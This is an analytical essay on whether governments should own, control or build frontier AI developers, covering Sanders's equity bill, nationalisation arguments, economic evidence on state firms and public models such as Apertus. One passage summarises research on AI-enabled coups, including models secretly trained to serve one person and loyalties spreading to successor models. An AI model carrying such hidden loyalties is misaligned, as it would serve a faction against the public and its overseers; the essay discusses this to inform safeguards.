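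Suppose a company worth $1 billion, already half public, wants to raise $100 million from new investors for a data centre. Under the matching rule, old and new private shareholders would together still own half of the company. If the data centre added $150 million to the company's value, the private half would be worth $575 million. The new investors would need $100 million of that to break even, which would leave the old owners with $475 million, $25 million less than before. The old owners would gain only if the data centre added more than $200 million, twice its cost.

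A company that paid for the data centre out of its profits would avoid this problem, because the public would bear half the cost and get half the gain. The rule would therefore do the most harm to young developers that depend on new investors. Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* lists recent financing rounds of $65 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI.

Norway shows that investors will accept the state taking a very large share of profits if it also shares the costs. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, but lets them deduct most of their investment immediately and refunds much of the tax value of their losses. The companies still invest more than 200 billion kroner (about $20 billion) a year.

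Changing the terms after companies have invested is riskier. In 2007 Venezuela demanded that its state oil company hold at least 60 per cent of several foreign-run oil projects. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left, Total and Statoil stayed with smaller holdings, and Chevron and BP kept their existing shares. Venezuela's oil output later collapsed, although mismanagement, low prices and American sanctions were also to blame. Oil companies can only drill where there is oil, but AI engineers and investors can move more easily. *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (Beecher Local, 2026) reports analysts' warnings that the bill would drive AI work offshore. The bill's rules against moving abroad would apply to an existing American company, but not to one founded in Toronto.

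Small stakes seem to do little harm. Anthropic announced its 5 per cent pledge a month before its shares began trading in November, and Gulf News reports that the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, already a shareholder, bought more in the offering. Investors bought knowing about the pledge, but that is weak evidence of how they would treat a 50 per cent transfer with voting rights.

A government can also avoid the problem by paying for its shares. Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027* reports that Canada will invest up to C$1.6 billion in the AI developer Cohere as part of a financing round, and will put C$25 billion into a new national fund. If the US Treasury had bought half of Anthropic's $65 billion round on the same terms as other investors, the matching rule would not have discouraged anyone, but taxpayers would have paid $32.5 billion.

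## What the state could do with control

Sanders wants the public to restrain AI companies as well as receive yearly payments from a sovereign wealth fund. The payments alone would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Restraining the companies requires someone to vote the public's shares, and his bill gives that job to a new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI.

### The seven commissioners

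According to the U.S. Senate summary of the bill, the commission would have a chair, a vice chair and one member each for labour, the management of large funds, AI safety, privacy and public safety. Congress would draw up a list of names, the president would nominate people from it, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These aims can conflict, so commissioners could cite the law either to delay a release for public safety or to allow it to protect the company's finances.

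Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, whose governors set interest rates without taking orders from the president. Even with the limit on party members, a president with four loyal commissioners out of seven would have a majority and could control half of every large AI company, although Congress's list would narrow the president's choice of commissioners.

Sanders wrote in June that the government would have equal representation on each company's board in addition to its shareholder votes. On a board of ten, the public and the private owners would each have five directors. A resolution needs a majority, so the five public directors could block a merger, a bonus plan or a contract for a new data centre.

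A release is harder to stop, because managers usually launch products without asking the board. The five public directors could propose a delay, but the other five could defeat it, and the model would go on sale. The commission would need a company rule requiring the board to approve every frontier release, so that a tied vote would block it. It could probably pass this rule at a shareholders' meeting, where half of the votes is usually enough.

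El-Sayed's campaign plan, Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), would have the public appoint or elect half the directors plus one. On a board of eleven, six public directors could order a delay or replace the chief executive. The plan would also bar the public directors from ever working for a major technology company afterwards.

### One release under three kinds of ownership

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. The developer's safety staff want three more months to strengthen the filters that block hacking requests. Managers expect the delay to cost the company $3 billion, so they decide to release it on schedule.

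If the government holds a passive 10 per cent stake, as it does in Intel, officials may first learn of a dispute at the company from the news. They can then sell the shares or call the chief executive. The call might work, but only because the government also controls federal contracts and export licences, and it would have those powers without owning any shares.

A golden share would let the state veto a model's release only if its terms cover releases. Preferably, they would also cover large training runs, internal use and the publication of weights. Officials would need the company's test results, or testers of their own, to know what its safety staff know. Even then, the state could block a release but could not make the company improve the model's filters. Managers could wait, do little work on them and ask again.

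Under full state management, officials could delay the release, move 200 engineers onto the filters, offer the model to hospital security teams first and stop paying bonuses for meeting launch dates. They could also decide how the company's own staff use the model, something an approval authority would struggle to monitor. But nobody in the company could refuse the government. If the armed forces wanted the model in May without filters, the same officials could hand it over despite the safety staff's objections.

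### Why a public owner might slow down

The safety case for public ownership is that private owners would bear only part of the losses from a large disaster. Suppose the three months of extra work would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 per cent to half of 1 per cent. If the company is worth $200 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so the work saves them at most $1 billion on average. Since it costs them $3 billion, they release the model without it. For society as a whole, the work would prevent an expected $5 billion of damage, so an owner that also counted other people's losses would wait.

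If the public fund owned half, its share of the $3 billion cost of the delay would be $1.5 billion, or less than $5 for each American.

Competition also pushes companies to hurry. If a delay at OpenAI moved $10 billion of value to Anthropic, someone who owned shares only in OpenAI would lose money, while a fund that owned half of each company would lose $5 billion on one and gain $5 billion on the other. The fund could also slow all the companies together, whereas competitors that agreed on a delay among themselves might break antitrust law. However, economists worry that investors who own several competitors weaken competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that such ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent, although other researchers dispute the figure. The commission's duty to promote fair competition might discourage it from coordinating the companies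 at all.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders point out that people who feared unrestrained corporate development founded both companies, and that the market then changed each of them. On this view, good intentions can't survive a constant need for investors' money, and a state would not need the investors. Sam Altman has also mused that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI here means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Futurism reports that he also said nationalisation did not seem very likely.

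### Ackerman's case for seizing the companies

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) made the most radical recent case for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column published by the news site Zeteo on 30 October. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of people nobody should trust. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He also cites the OpenAI board's complaint in 2023 that Sam Altman was "not consistently candid".

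Ackerman reads Anthropic's draft bill as allowing a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. That is unfair, since a threshold for halting a release does not make smaller harms lawful. He is more persuasive about secrecy. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies believe their own warnings or issue them to make their products sound powerful before a share sale. An owner could find out by reading the internal test results, but an inspector with legal powers could do the same without owning shares.

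Ackerman republished his column with a preface after readers took it for a call to bail the companies out. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he wrote that the owners should get nothing and that the Defense Production Act could force the change of ownership, but existing law allows neither.

Ackerman's deeper argument is about power. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in Forever Wars, argues that only the state can match the AI billionaires, who are trying to make it dependent on their products. If they are succeeding, nationalisation would hand the models to officials they already influence. Ackerman has spent much of his career criticising American surveillance and wars, and the agencies he has criticised would be among the first to want the seized models. To make his case, he needs to explain how the public would control the state after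 nationalisation.

### Do states race too?

A state that owned the companies would face less pressure to make a profit but might face more pressure from rival states. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) noted that the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its 2025 AI plan. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that treating AI as a race makes any restraint on the companies look unpatriotic.

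How the state used its control would depend largely on why it took over. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the decision to nationalize in both capitals to depend on how officials perceive the risks and on sudden leaps in the technology. A government that took over the companies because it feared falling behind China would want them to go faster, while one that did so after a disaster would have a mandate to slow them down.

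The nuclear arms race shows what a state may do without a profit motive. In December 1949, operators at Hanford, the US government's plutonium plant in Washington State, deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine over farms and towns so that the military could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released fewer than 30 curies of radioactive iodine. Residents did not learn of the Hanford release until 1986.

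But states can also agree to stop. The United States and the Soviet Union ended most nuclear testing above ground in 1963, and the world's stock of warheads has since fallen from a peak of about 70,000 to around 12,000. Companies can't sign treaties or send inspectors to a foreign rival, but a government can do both without owning its AI companies, because ordinary law can bind private firms to a treaty's terms.

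### When public ownership beats a contract

Ownership of an AI developer matters mainly because the owner decides whatever contracts and regulations leave out. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built the standard economic model of the choice between public and private ownership, with prisons as their main example. They note that a regulation can count as a contract in the model, so the model also applies to approval laws.

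In the model, a manager can spend effort on cutting costs, which saves *c* but does damage *b* that no contract can specify. The manager can also work on improving quality, which brings a net gain of *q*. Public and private owners reward these efforts differently.

| | Reward for cutting costs | Reward for improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Society | *c* − *b* | *q* |
| Private contractor | *c* | *q*/2 |
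| Public manager | *λ*(*c* − *b*)/2 | *λq*/2 |

The contractor owns the prison, so he can cut costs without permission and ignore the damage. To profit from an improvement, he must persuade the government to pay for it, and in the model they split the gain. The public manager needs permission both to cut costs and to make improvements. The government can also replace her and keep part of her idea. The parameter *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how hard she is to replace.

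Suppose cheaper guards would save $10 million, cause $9 million of harm through extra violence and take $2 million of effort to arrange. Society would be $1 million worse off. The contractor would gain $8 million after effort, so it goes ahead. The public manager, with *λ* at 0.5, would get $250,000 for her $2 million of effort, so she doesn't. Now suppose a better training scheme would bring a net gain of $10 million for $4 million of effort. The contractor would get $5 million, so it introduces the scheme. The public manager would get only $2.5 million, so she doesn't.

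Public ownership is better when cost-cutting does a lot of hidden damage and new ideas matter little. Hart and colleagues think prisons may fit that description. A Tennessee government report recorded 214 injuries over 15 months at a privately run prison, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, though the prisons may have counted differently. For weapons, private suppliers are better under the model, because the government can test whether a missile meets its specifications and invention matters enormously.

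For frontier AI, the two conditions favour different kinds of ownership. No regulation can fully specify how hard a red team should try, how long engineers should investigate an odd result or whether they feel free to report doubts, so the hidden damage from cost-cutting could be large. It could even exceed the savings. Hart and colleagues exclude that case to keep their model simple, but it would strengthen the argument for public ownership. However, innovation matters at least as much in AI as in weapons, which favours private ownership.

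In the paper, schools have the same mixture, and competition settles the question because parents can leave a school that cuts corners. Competition would do less for AI. Customers will abandon a model that gives them bad answers, but a hospital that loses its records to a hacker using the model was probably never the developer's customer.

AI researchers are scarce and therefore hard to replace, which also changes the comparison. If nobody could replace the manager in the example, *λ* would be 1, and she would get $5 million for the training scheme, the same as the contractor. She would introduce it and still leave the guards alone. A state-owned developer might therefore innovate nearly as well as a private one, provided its researchers stayed.

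The model first assumes that the government wants what the public wants. When Hart and colleagues drop that assumption, the result depends on how politicians misbehave. Politicians who take bribes will privatise too much, because companies will pay well for contracts. Corruption in government purchasing is therefore a reason to keep a service public. Politicians who reward supporters with jobs will keep too much in public hands, so patronage is a reason to privatise. AI companies' heavy political spending makes the first problem easy to imagine, and a president who rewards loyalty would create the second.

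### The record of state-owned firms

Most studies find that private firms perform better than state-owned ones. *Public versus Private Ownership*, a review of the debate, found the evidence clearer than the theory. Of the 52 studies it covered, 32 found that private firms performed better, 5 found that state-owned firms did, and 15 found no clear difference.

Studies have also found that firms became more profitable after governments sold them. William Megginson, Robert Nash and Matthias van Randenborgh (1994) compared 61 companies in 18 countries before and after the sale, and average profit rose from 5.5 to 8 per cent of sales. In Mexico, Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes (1999) found that operating profit as a share of sales rose by 24 percentage points at 218 former state firms. They attributed more than half of the gain to higher productivity and about a third to savings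 on the wages of laid-off workers. Governments choose which companies to sell and when, so these comparisons may overstate the benefits of privatisation.

Mixed ownership may be no better than full state ownership. Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining (1989) compared the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States and found that firms with mixed ownership did as badly as state firms, or worse on profit. One explanation is that public and private owners make conflicting demands on managers. Sanders's bill would give every large AI company both public and private owners.

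The evidence on innovation is more mixed. Wolfe (2019), in *Innovation at SOEs*, reports that European listed companies with state ownership spent more on research than private ones because banks lent to them more readily. They got fewer patents per dollar, and those patents were cited more often but had less commercial value. The extra spending disappeared where politicians facing elections controlled the company or had appointed its managers. *Innovation of Chinese POEs and SOEs* finds that private firms in China were more innovative than state firms, but only in provinces with well-developed markets. *Innovation in State-owned Enterprises* questions the usual belief that state firms innovate less and suggests that policy could combine state ownership with competition.

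Profit is also a poor measure of a public owner that is meant to give up some profit. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a column against giving Washington power over AI, cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025 and Amtrak's adjusted operating loss of $598.4 million, but concedes that these don't prove a federal AI regulator would fail. Both organisations lose money partly because Congress wants mail and train service in places where it is unprofitable.

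It would be more useful to know whether state-owned firms are safer. Volkswagen, which Wilkins and Tucker cite in favour of public stakes, is a cautionary example. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20 per cent of the company's votes, enough to block major decisions, and its politicians sit on the supervisory board. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. There is no public evidence that the state's representatives knew, despite their seats on the board.

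### Power in one government's hands

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove an old protection against the seizure of power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to take buildings and officials to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might not refuse.

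"AI-Enabled Coups" describes several ways AI could help someone seize power. A leader could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a developer could train a model to secretly serve one person, and that loyalty might spread as the model helped to build others. A small group could also keep the best hacking and planning systems to itself. A company's chief executive could attempt any of these, so private ownership would not rule out a coup.

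State ownership would, however, bring the models closer to the control of the president, who already commands the army. Anthropic, as a private company, refused the Defense Department in February. The directors of a nationalised Anthropic could hardly have done so, because they would have owed their jobs to the government.

Hart and colleagues make the best argument for public ownership on this point. They think a government should own its nuclear weapons because it can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects treason, whereas it would have to wait for a private company to break its contract. The power to dismiss protects against a disloyal general, but not against a president who wants to stay in office illegally, because the president holds that power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards that would apply to any owner, such as testing models for hidden loyalties, giving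 several institutions access to the strongest systems and having the armed forces buy from more than one supplier. If the only developer were state-owned, the armed forces would have no second supplier.

### Surveillance and censorship

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has attacked both public ownership and pre-approval. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reported in June that he also warned against nationalisation. After the midterms, he predicted that pre-approval would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). He expects regulators to hold up models until developers deal with complaints about "disinformation and misinformation".

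The danger he describes would be greater under ownership. A regulator that refuses a model has to issue a decision, which the developer can publish and challenge in court. A state-appointed director can simply ask the company to change how its chatbot discusses the president, and customers would see an ordinary product update. A small holding can be enough to get a seat on the board. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and the right to appoint one of its three directors.

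American courts might offer little protection against censorship. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment binds Amtrak, because Congress created the company for public purposes and the government permanently appoints most of its directors. Congress did not create the AI companies, and Sanders's fund would hold only half of their shares and half of their board seats, so a court could easily treat them as private. The companies could then censor answers in ways the government is not allowed to.

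Chat records raise a similar problem. Police generally need a legal order to make a private company hand over customers' conversations, but public directors might be able to ask to see them. One commissioner in seven would represent privacy, which is weak protection. Congress could do more by barring the fund's directors from seeing individual customers' data and requiring that every instruction they give about a model's answers be published.

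### Losing the staff

A government can acquire a company's shares, computers and model weights, but its researchers can resign. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, stresses tacit knowledge, the skill that people never write down. When OpenAI's board exercised its legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

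Pay would be one problem. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, mocks the idea that a government could find "more affordable mission-driven staff" for this work. That objection is strongest against an agency that pays civil service salaries, such as a government laboratory. A state-owned company could keep paying market rates, although its shares would attract fewer people if the government could dilute or freeze them.

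Some researchers might prefer a public owner. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and a company that could move more slowly might have kept him. Someone who wants development to slow down would accept a few resignations, unless those who left joined a faster rival or moved abroad.

### Political management

Besides his constitutional objection, Somin warns in The Volokh Conspiracy that Sanders's plan would give the government dangerous control over a vital industry, much as Trump's deals do. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that it would politicise the industry, deter innovation and give China the lead. The European R&D evidence partly supports this complaint, since state ownership raised research spending only where politicians did not interfere. A commission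 with a duty to protect workers could face pressure to stop layoffs before an election, or to put a data centre in a senator's state.

Norway limits political pressure on the oil company Equinor, in which the state owns 67 per cent, by letting ministers act only through the shareholders' meeting and leaving the running of the business to the board. The same rule would make it harder for a public owner of an AI company to intervene at short notice over one risky model. A fund that kept its distance would invest better but do less to protect safety, so Congress would have to specify which decisions it wanted the commissioners to interfere in.

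### When the owner is also the regulator

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suspect that AI firms offer equity because they expect officials protecting the public's investment to adopt favourable policies worth more than the equity. If an approval authority had doubts about a model on which the fund's next payout depended, Congress could face a conflict of interest, because it would set the authority's budget and also spend the payout.

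Governments already enforce the law less strictly against facilities they own. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016) compared thousands of publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public power plants and hospitals were 20 per cent more likely than private ones to commit serious violations of the Clean Air Act, and regulators were 20 per cent less likely to fine them for violations.

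The closest precedent for AI is the US Atomic Energy Commission. Congress created it in 1946 to take nuclear technology out of military hands, and it owned the weapons plants, including Hanford. In 1954 Congress let private companies build nuclear power stations and told the commission both to encourage the industry and to keep it safe. A study for the commission in 1957 estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in 1965 raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths, but the commission did not publish it, and the public saw it only in 1973. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems in the reactors it was licensing.

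A 1974 law abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing power stations, while research and the weapons plants went to a separate agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Private reactors therefore got an independent regulator, but most of the government's own weapons plants did not. The department continued to police itself for years, and cleaning up the Hanford weapons site will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In 1988 Congress set up an outside board to oversee safety at the weapons plants, but the board can only recommend changes, not order them. If the state owned AI developers, an approval authority would need the power to refuse their models as well as those of private developers.

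## Building public AI instead of buying companies

A government that wants public control of AI can also build its own models. A public developer would need money, computers and staff. Congress would only have to approve the funding, which avoids the legal problems of taking shares in existing companies. But OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals would stay in private hands and could go on releasing models as before.

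Proposals for public AI developers differ in purpose. A public option would offer openly available models and computing power alongside commercial services. A national project would gather a country's leading researchers and chips in one secure programme, mainly to stay ahead of foreign rivals. A joint international laboratory would let several countries share the costs and results. Under one proposal, this laboratory would be the only body in the world allowed to build advanced AI.

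### The case for a public option

Americans already use public options such as public schools, which coexist with private ones, and the Postal Service, which competes with FedEx, according to Vanderbilt University's *Project on Public Options and Governance*. These services give customers an alternative to private firms and serve people those firms neglect. The law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania argued in 2023 that a few companies already dominate critical parts of the AI industry or soon will.

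Sitaraman was also an author of Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). Under its definition of public AI, which Lockwood quotes in his critique, the public would provide, own and operate some layers of the technology, such as cloud computing, data and models, and the government would regulate private AI firms somewhat like utilities. The plan needs this regulation because building a public model doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous one.

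In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier expects federally funded models to set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice for private developers. He and Nathan E. Sanders also object that companies decide in secret how their models behave. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), they urge Canada to spend its C$2 billion computing programme on a fully open public model instead of using it to attract private capital.

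Many governments have started with computing power, which universities and small companies struggle to afford. California is looking into a public cluster of AI chips for start-ups and non-profit researchers, according to Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025). A government can also give out vouchers for computing power from private companies, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses India as an example. Vouchers are quicker to arrange, but the money may go to the same cloud companies that a public option is meant to compete with.

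### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the country's national supercomputing centre released a public model called Apertus in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, reported training the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it not in English. Training took about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so an approval law with the same threshold would not cover Apertus.

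*Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) estimates that the computing for Apertus cost between $36 million and $100 million, assuming 6 to 10 million chip-hours at $6 to $10 each. Some cloud companies have rented comparable chips for less than half that hourly rate, so the true cost may be lower. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and about 80 other people contributed. They could start quickly because Switzerland already had a supercomputer with nearly 11,000 suitable chips.

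The team published its code and instructions for rebuilding the training data, so outsiders can check what the model was trained on. It removed more than 2.5 million documents whose owners had opted out of AI training. It also ignored some tokens when updating the parameters during training, which makes the model less able to repeat long passages word for word. These steps address part of Senator Sanders's complaint about unpaid creative work, although writers who did not opt out still receive no payment.

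Apertus was weak by commercial standards. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 69.6 per cent, while GPT-5 scored above 92. Sanders and Schneier compare it to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated in Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr* that at launch the model was about two years behind the best American ones. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, also accepts images and audio and reasons better, but Artificialy finds it still trails other open-weight models on tasks with many steps. The team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027.

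After a year, Apertus had more than four million downloads. Downloads don't measure how many people use a model, but the head of its user community knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. According to CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, a news outlet in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. The Zurich agency Liip tested the model for a service that answers residents' questions, but has not used it for clients because its answers stray too far from their sources. A non-profit project offers Apertus to the public for free on donated computers, and may later turn to advertising or subscriptions.

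Singapore's public programme, SEA-LION, shows how hard it is for a small developer to keep up. It trained its first models from scratch, then switched to adapting open models from Google and Alibaba, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. It has since adapted Apertus as well.

Apertus gives its users a model that no company can withdraw or change. It puts little pressure on the price or safety of the best commercial models, because it can't do the same work. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Apertus works better as a benchmark for developers' conduct, since it shows that a developer can honour opt-outs and still produce a useful model.

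A public developer that reached the frontier would have to reconsider releasing its models openly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can undo the safeguards in an open model, so they filtered the training data and did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks. Publishing the weights is reasonable for a model as capable as GPT-3.5, but not for one that could take over a company's network.

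Public money also doesn't guarantee public control. The Apertus team wrote its own charter of 11 principles and tested it in a survey of about 140 Swiss residents. The project was designed to give politicians little influence. Sanders and Schneier think citizens may expect more oversight, as they would of a public water company. The scientists prefer independence, which also protects the model from a government that might want flattering answers.

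### India's support for Sarvam

India pays private companies to build national models. The IndiaAI Mission, which began in 2024 with more than ₹10,300 crore (about $1.1 billion), has selected 12 organisations, according to Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI’s $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push*. The best known is Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that builds models for Indian languages and has produced a 105-billion-parameter model with the programme's support. Raj reported in *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions* that the government covers up to 40 per cent of the selected companies' computing costs.

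The government might take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. Sarvam would issue convertible instruments, which turn into shares when the company raises money from investors. At the $1.5 billion valuation of its 2026 funding round, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?* reported that the government had allocated Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia chips. Buying them would cost about $130 million at the highest price the newspaper gives, but Sarvam can only use the chips and does not own them.

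A holding that small would give the state almost no say over what Sarvam releases. India wants a domestic industry, and the shares let taxpayers recover some of the cost if it succeeds. At the start of December the government committed $21 million to a smaller developer, Soket AI, on similar terms. That was nearly 78 per cent of the company's funding round, so the eventual stake could be much larger than the one in Sarvam.

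Harish Mehta, a founder of the Indian software industry's trade body, doubts that governments should back national champions at all. He argues that a model, unlike a road, has to be improved continuously, and the people who can do that may leave. State support has also raised questions about who benefits. In November a senior official denied that Sarvam had misused it by selling services commercially and said AI companies need revenue, according to NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*.

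Sarvam plans to train a model with more than a trillion parameters on 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Financial Express' *Sarvam AI set for fresh $74 million round*. In the summer it promised to launch the model within six months, and the result will be a better test of what India's approach can produce.

### A secret national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government-led effort in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. He expected the United States to have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would join more or less willingly, somewhat like defence contractors, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He argued that start-ups could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies, and that a comfortable lead over China would give the United States time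 to work on safety.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that also compared it to the Manhattan Project. But the Genesis Mission applies the Energy Department's supercomputers and data to scientific research, and leaves frontier development to the companies. Kalash thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize a leading developer.

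Gathering frontier development in one place would end the race among American companies. Researchers who found a problem could stop to fix it without losing customers to a rival. One site would be easier to guard than five, and scarce chips would go to a single large effort instead of several similar ones.

The site would also be a more valuable target for spies and saboteurs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an openly announced race for dominance would provoke China to sabotage the project. Rose Hadshar and colleagues at the research group Forethought found that having only one such project in the West would have uncertain effects on racing and security, and leaned against the idea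 because it would concentrate power.

A single project would also have limited time to spend on safety. If it wanted to stay ahead of China, it could pause for roughly seven months in total, the average American lead, unless merging the companies first widened that lead.

A government AI project alone would only give private companies one more competitor. To end the race, the government would have to absorb their staff and chips or forbid them to train large models. Congress did something similar in 1946, when it gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material such as plutonium. Hardly anyone outside the government had any at the time, whereas private companies now own millions of AI chips. Absorbing the companies would also raise the same legal problems as nationalisation.

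### A joint international laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members pay according to national income and have one vote each. Its founding treaty excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2025, with a budget of €30 billion to €35 billion for the first three years. Public AI's *Try Apertus* page describes a related proposal, "An Airbus for AI", which would combine existing national laboratories and leading companies into a new frontier developer.

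CERN's rule of publishing its results suits particle physics, because nobody can misuse a measurement of the Higgs boson. An AI laboratory with the same rule would have to publish dangerous models. CERN's rule of one vote per member country is also a problem, because the United States has most of the leading AI companies and would have little reason to let smaller members outvote it.

Hadshar and Will MacAskill examined a different precedent, Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system. Votes were proportional to investment, so the United States, which began with about 61 per cent, led the organisation. Other members got a technology that few could have built alone. More than 100 countries eventually joined, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. An AI laboratory run on these terms would be more acceptable to the United States,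 but its smaller members would have to trust the United States not to cut them off.

Laboratories like these would compete with private developers without restricting them. In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much more restrictive approach, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other advanced development. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as software for reading medical scans. This would be stricter than pre-approval, because private developers could not get permission for a frontier model however safe it was.

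Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis do not address whether a ban on large training runs is politically feasible or how to enforce it. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous atomic activity. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first and refused to give up its own veto over punishments. A training ban has the advantage that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But a country outside the agreement that already had enough chips could keep training large models, while the members would have given up their own developers.

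### Public budgets beside private ones

After reporting first-quarter earnings in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, Tom's Hardware reported. That is about $2 billion a day, much of it for data centres. The table compares this with public efforts, using the price per chip-hour that Sanders and Schneier assumed for Apertus.

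| Public effort | Cost | Compared with $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland's AI computing grant, each year | $60 million to $100 million | About 0.01% |
| IndiaAI Mission, in total | About $1.1 billion | 0.15% |
| Proposed "CERN for AI", each year | About $12 billion to $14 billion | Under 2% |
| Manhattan Project, in total, in today's money | Roughly $35 billion | About 5% |
| All US federal research and development, each year | $200 billion | 28% |
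| Largest AI computing cluster in 2030, as Aschenbrenner forecast | Over $1 trillion | Over 138% |

The comparison exaggerates what a public developer would need, because the four companies also use their data centres to run search engines, show advertisements and rent computers to other businesses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and costs have risen quickly since. A public developer trying to match the best private models would probably need more than $10 billion a year, at least 100 times the Swiss grant. That would be about a tenth of Switzerland's federal budget but 5 per cent of what the United States spends on research.

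A national project on the scale Aschenbrenner imagined would cost far more, and he expected private companies to pay for much of it. MAGIC might need less money, since a laboratory with no competitors could choose its own pace, but it would also need inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has a regular budget of just over €400 million a year.

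Schneier and Sanders suggest that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail, the government should turn their research teams into national laboratories and run their data centres like power or water utilities. They would also cut researchers' pay to civil service levels, at the risk of losing the staff.

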